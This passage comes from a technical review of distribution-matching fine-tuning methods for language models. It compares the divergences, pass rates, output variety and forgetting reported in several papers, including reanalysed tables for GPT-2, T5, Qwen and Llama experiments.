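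Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on 13 tasks with eight measures, mostly using the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The tasks included positive sentiment, required words, gender balance, factual summaries and compilable code. For four required words, forward KL did worse than every alternative they could apply, even when they measured the result by forward KL. They suspect that noise in the weights was the cause. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse.

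On the sentiment task, reverse KL produced the most positive texts, but it moved far from the base model, lost variety and did not reduce the other three divergences. Jensen–Shannon did best overall on that task, and it gave a good balance between meeting the requirement and keeping variety in all the experiments that Go and colleagues summarize. Reverse KL was best on gender balance, though apparently with some loss of variety. In another task, a classifier scored how favourably the model wrote about religious groups. The base model's score for Muslims was 68% of its score for Christians, and f-DPG raised this ratio to 80% on average.

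They also built targets from models with the same architecture as the policy, so an exact match was possible. Forward KL still lagged and had noisy weights. Reverse KL lost variety early in training but could recover it. They repeated the comparison on the sentiment task with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Scores improved with size, and the general order of the divergences stayed the same.

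### Does the divergence or the target reduce variety?

Reinforcement learning has since become the standard way to train models on problems with checkable answers, and it has again made their outputs less varied. Trained models are more often right on the first attempt, but over many attempts they may solve fewer problems than the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the choice of divergence. In their work on Lean proofs, they used a family of divergences with a parameter α, where 0 gives forward KL and 1 gives reverse KL. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others.

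With α = 0.25, the model solved more of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts than with any other method tested. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched reinforcement learning on single attempts but solved fewer problems over many attempts than at low α. The target was the same throughout, so the choice of divergence must have caused the change. The results don't show whether it did so by changing which reachable policy was best or by changing the course of training.

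Their comparison with reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because most of those runs had no KL penalty, and a run with a strong penalty kept more variety. This agrees with the theory in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), in which variety keeps falling without a penalty, while a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy.

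Other papers also blame reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that FlowRL trains by minimizing reverse KL even though it has an explicit target distribution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends forward KL, but in the penalty, where it replaces KL(π, a) with KL(a, π). This changes the target distribution as well as how training approaches it. In the four-text example with β = 0.2, the best policy under the reversed penalty passes 85% of the time instead of 97%.

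GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions tend to define targets that are already concentrated. Under the formula for p_z, if two answers earn the same reward and the base model gives one 99 times as often as the other, the target does too. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.01, the target multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 22,000. Their remedy, MARA, defines a new target with several separate peaks.

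The two groups partly mean different things by variety. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the base model's correct answers in the same proportions, which the GDC target does by construction. GX-Chen and colleagues want several good answers to be common, even if the base model rarely gives some of them, and no choice of divergence can achieve this with the GDC target.

In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) identify a moving target as another cause. They describe pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training one model to imitate another) as matching a fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward also approximately matches a distribution, but its target is the current policy's own distribution over passing answers. An ideal update would leave that distribution unchanged, but real updates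 are noisy, and no fixed target corrects the errors. In the four-text example, the target set by the drifted policy's passing texts would have a ratio of fifteen to one between texts 3 and 4, whereas DPG would still pull the policy back to three to one. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this noise lowers variety on average even when each update is correct on average.

They propose penalizing only changes in the distribution over correct answers, which leaves the model free to become correct more often. When the reference is the base model, this penalty is a reverse KL to the GDC target, and it stays finite because it ignores incorrect answers. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, the new penalty preserved variety among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and consistently gave higher accuracy. Models trained with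 no penalty were more accurate on problems like those in training, but did far worse on the hardest test set.

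## Checking that the requirement is met and abilities are kept

A fine-tuned model can pass its scorer every time but write nonsense, or stay close to the base model but almost never pass. To catch both failures, Korbak and colleagues tracked several measures during training.

The metrics included the pass rate, the remaining distance to the target, KL(p, π), and the distance from the base model, KL(π, a). KL(π, a) is easier to estimate than KL(p, π) because it does not require Z.

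Measuring variety requires both Distinct-n, which falls when a text repeats its own words or phrases, and Self-BLEU, which rises when different texts share the same phrases. When GPT-2 was trained with REINFORCE to write negative texts, Distinct-1 fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so each text looked fairly normal on its own. But the texts had become much more alike, and Self-BLEU rose from 0.82 to 0.93. Models with a specific task, such as translation, also need to be tested on how well they still do it.

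### Translation, summaries and code

The ICML experiments used two small models, Google's 60-million-parameter T5-small to translate and summarize, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 125M to write Python. For translation, Korbak and colleagues took 5,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings for training and another 5,000 for testing. The requirement was that the model write the numbers from one to nine as digits in its French translations.

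CDPG raised the pass rate from 0.6% to about 70% while barely lowering BLEU, a score based on overlap with a human translation. Some loss was unavoidable because the human translators had also spelled the numbers out.

REINFORCE also raised the pass rate, but by filling its translations with digits, and BLEU collapsed. Its translation of a sentence about Parliament's "first two decisions" begins "La position des 222-2, (DE), 223221225552" and continues in the same way. CDPG translated the sentence into ordinary French, with "2 premières décisions" in the right place.

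KL-control hardly changed the model. Its penalty weight β started at 0.2, and if every sentence had the same 0.6% pass rate, the target distribution implied by that weight would pass about 47% of the time. So the penalty alone doesn't explain why the model changed so little, and the training probably failed.

The printed translations also show a flaw in the scorer, which treats every "one" as a number. In a sentence about power plants, CDPG translates "one planned in Morocco and one in Turkey" as "1 planifiée au Maroc, 1 en Turquie", which is poor French, but the scorer passes it. The scorer fails only one of CDPG's five examples, a good translation of a sentence containing "and one that has been cause for most debate".

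To meet the requirement, a summary of a news article must name at least four entities, such as people, places or organizations, all of which appear in the article. CDPG's summaries named more entities, and a larger share of them came from the article. Their overlap with human summaries also rose, although CDPG did not use those summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the base model had named too few entities.

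REINFORCE's summaries named many entities, but these were no more likely to come from the article, and the summaries overlapped less with the human ones. Some of the printed examples copy the article's opening almost word for word. KL-control again stayed very close to the base model, and in four of the printed examples its summary is identical to the base model's. The charts for this task track seven measures but not the pass rate, so they don't show how often CDPG met the full requirement.

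Checking names is also a weak test of accuracy, because it can't catch errors in how people are related. One article is about a boy called Sammy, whose father Justin needs a kidney. Laney Griner is Justin's wife and Sammy's mother, but CDPG's summary calls her "his wife and mother". The base model's summary has the same mistake without naming her.

In the code task, the model received the first line of a Python function, which gives the function's name and arguments, and wrote the rest. CDPG raised the share of functions that compiled from about 40% to about 65%. In a separate run, CDPG reduced the average number of violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide, from about four per function. More functions also compiled in that run, because many style violations are also compilation errors.

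Models fine-tuned with REINFORCE wrote shorter functions, which leave less room for mistakes. Those fine-tuned with KL-control wrote longer functions with less structure and a lot of repetition. One example in the paper compiles even though it is mainly the word "headers" joined to itself over and over. CDPG preserved the length and structural complexity of the base model's functions. It also preserved the base model's range of rare tokens in all four tasks, while the other two methods reduced it.

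CDPG's gain in compilable code is modest compared with what simple filtering can do. If all function headers were equally hard, sampling a second function whenever the first failed to compile would raise the pass rate from 40% to 64%. This takes an average of 1.6 samples per function and no training, whereas CDPG needs one sample per function but days of training.

### Ten requirements for GPT-2

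The NeurIPS experiments used the small version of GPT-2 and ten separate requirements. Six of these each set one condition for every text: containing the word "amazing", containing the word "WikiLeaks", containing at least one word from a list about science, containing at least one word from a list about politics, being classified as positive in sentiment, or being classified as negative.

REINFORCE reached a 100% pass rate on all six, but it moved between 65 and 117 nats from the base model. Its output for the politics list is mostly "the state of the state" repeated. The other methods stayed much closer to the base model. On politics, KL-control passed 100% of the time at 5.92 nats, and GDC++ passed 49% of the time at 1.35 nats. On "WikiLeaks", KL-control passed 68% of the time at 6.03 nats, and GDC++ passed 77% of the time at 7.53 nats.

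Korbak and colleagues conclude that GDC and GDC++ meet requirements while staying much closer to the base model and keeping more variety. GDC++ had lower Self-BLEU than KL-control on five of the six tasks, all but "WikiLeaks". But on four of the six, between 40% and 51% of GDC++'s texts failed the requirement. Failing texts can be the same as the base model's, which lowers the measured distance and probably helps variety too.

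The remaining four tasks involved proportions and used a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia biographies. One required half the texts to mention a woman, and another required science, art, sports and business words to each appear in a quarter of the texts. The other two required every text to cover a given topic and half the texts to use mostly female pronouns. On a scale where 1 means full success, GDC++ scored 0.81 and 0.95 on the first two tasks and 0.85 and 0.70 on the last two. It stayed slightly closer to the base model than GDC did on all four.

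Korbak and colleagues did not run REINFORCE or KL-control on these tasks. They could have run KL-control on at least the two tasks without a hard requirement, using a reward built from GDC's λs.

### Comparing the methods at unequal pass rates

A higher pass rate requires a larger move away from the base model, so part of the difference between KL-control and GDC++ is unavoidable. One can calculate that part. The closest policy with pass rate s is the GDC target for that proportion, and its distance from the base model is

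s · ln(s/Z) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − Z)).

At s = 1 this is −ln Z. Subtracting this minimum from the measured KL(π, a) leaves the movement that the pass rate does not account for. The table shows this difference for the six requirements that apply to every text. Z comes from the paper's estimates of −ln Z for the untrained model, shown in the second column.

| Requirement | Minimum for 100% (nats) | KL-control: pass rate | KL(π, a) | Excess | GDC++: pass rate | KL(π, a) | Excess |
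|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 6.02 | 82% | 5.88 | 1.4 | 69% | 4.74 | 1.2 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 68% | 6.03 | 0.9 | 77% | 7.53 | 1.5 |
| Science words | 2.79 | 100% | 5.88 | 3.1 | 54% | 2.11 | 1.3 |
| Politics words | 2.65 | 100% | 5.92 | 3.3 | 49% | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.06 | 98% | 5.98 | 4.1 | 60% | 1.88 | 1.3 |
| Negative sentiment | 2.14 | 95% | 6.00 | 4.2 | 51% | 1.63 | 1.2 |

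GDC++ is still ahead on five tasks, though only narrowly on "amazing", and KL-control is ahead on "WikiLeaks". The "WikiLeaks" result depends on Z, which is very small there and hard to estimate. If Z is 8 in 100,000, as Khalifa and colleagues reported, the excess is 0.2 nats for KL-control and 0.8 for GDC++. The text of the NeurIPS paper gives 1 in 100,000, but this cannot be right, because KL-control's pass rate would then require a distance of at least 7.2 nats and the measured distance is 6.03.

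KL-control ended close to 6 nats from the base model on every task because the researchers used an adaptive schedule that targets a set distance. The schedule lowers β when the policy is closer to the base model than the target and raises it when the policy is further away. Both papers list a target of 6.0 nats and report one KL-control run per task.

A policy can pass the politics requirement every time at 2.65 nats, so the schedule allowed more than twice the movement needed. But 6 nats is too little for "WikiLeaks", because no policy at 6.03 nats could use the word in more than about 77% of its texts. KL-control's 68% is not far below that limit. Its large excesses on the easier requirements may come mainly from the setting of 6.0. A fairer test would run KL-control at several distances and compare the methods at equal pass rates. GDC does have the advantage that its target needs no such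 setting, while a user of KL-control who picks the wrong distance gets the worse results in the table.

The low pass rates of GDC++ matter less if the scorer can still filter texts when the model is in use. For politics, getting one usable text takes about 14 samples from the base model and two from GDC++, so training saves fairly little. For "WikiLeaks", it takes about 5,000 samples from the base model and 1.3 from GDC++.

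The evidence has other weaknesses. In the paper's checklist, Korbak and colleagues justify omitting error bars by saying that variance between random seeds was negligible, but they give no figures. The forward KL estimates, already unreliable, also conflict with the results table's caption, according to which GDC++ got closer to the target than GDC on all ten tasks. For the combined sports requirement, the table lists a forward KL of 0.24 for GDC and 0.87 for GDC++, compared with 0.20 for the untrained model. If these figures are right, training moved both policies away from the target.

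Neither paper tested unrelated abilities, which is a larger gap. BLEU and the summary scores measure performance on the task the model was trained on, and the GPT-2 experiments measured only distance from the base model and variety in the output. The claim that these methods avoid catastrophic forgetting therefore depends on the assumption that a model close to the base model keeps its other skills.

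### Does staying close preserve other abilities?

Later work has tested this assumption on larger models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

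Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially when the models were trained on mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on inputs from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

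To test the explanation more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a very small network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

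They also worked out the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL from the starting network, which is the principle behind the GDC target. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When they trained a network on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, the two kept the old skill about equally well. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

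This supports the idea behind GDC, with some reservations. The best predictor was KL(a, π), while the 2022 papers measured KL(π, a). In the small network, KL(π, a) did nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation. But KL(a, π) is infinite for an exact GDC target, so it can only rank policies that still fail occasionally. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test DPG. They also leave open whether their findings hold for frontier models or for algorithms that draw samples from a separate model, as GDC does from its proposal.

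Their results also seem to conflict with the REINFORCE runs on GPT-2, where reward training without a penalty moved the model 65 nats or more. They prove that such training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds, but the proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which isn't generally true for neural networks. Different rewards probably explain part of the difference in results, because a policy can satisfy a check for one word by repeating it but can't solve a mathematics problem that way. The models, algorithms and training settings also differed.

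Keeping old skills also differs from keeping the base model's distribution. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) measured cross-entropy on held-out reference answers. Cross-entropy is low when a model gives those answers high probability. They compared supervised fine-tuning and reward training with their own method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT).

EBFT uses the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model as a long list of features for each text. It trains the model until the average features of its continuations match those of the reference texts. With a KL penalty, the best policy would have the same exponential form as GDC's target for proportions, but the experiments didn't include one. EBFT needs reference texts instead of the scorer that GDC needs.

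The coding experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 100,000 programming problems, with a reward for passing all the unit tests. The translation experiments used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 100,000 sentence pairs, with BLEU as the reward. The table gives the best results for each method. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better.

| Training | Coding accuracy | Coding cross-entropy | Translation (COMET) | Translation cross-entropy |
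|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.644 | 1.870 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.717 | 1.782 |
| Reward | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.697 | 2.454 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.725 | 1.670 |

Reward training made the coding model more accurate but more than doubled its cross-entropy. The increase was smaller, from 0.301 to 0.389, when reward training started from a model that had already had one round of supervised training. EBFT had an advantage on this measure because it trained on reference answers from the same datasets. That can explain why EBFT's cross-entropy fell below the base model's, but not why reward training raised cross-entropy so far above it.

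The two studies measured different things, so their results on supervised fine-tuning don't necessarily conflict. The first measured accuracy on unrelated tasks and found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. The second measured the probability of reference answers on the trained task, and supervised fine-tuning had better cross-entropy than reward training. When Jelassi and colleagues tested the coding models on eight programming languages outside their training data, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, which agrees with the first study, while EBFT raised it from 50.6% to 52.4%. They found similar gains from EBFT in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but reported no reward-trained models of those sizes for comparison.
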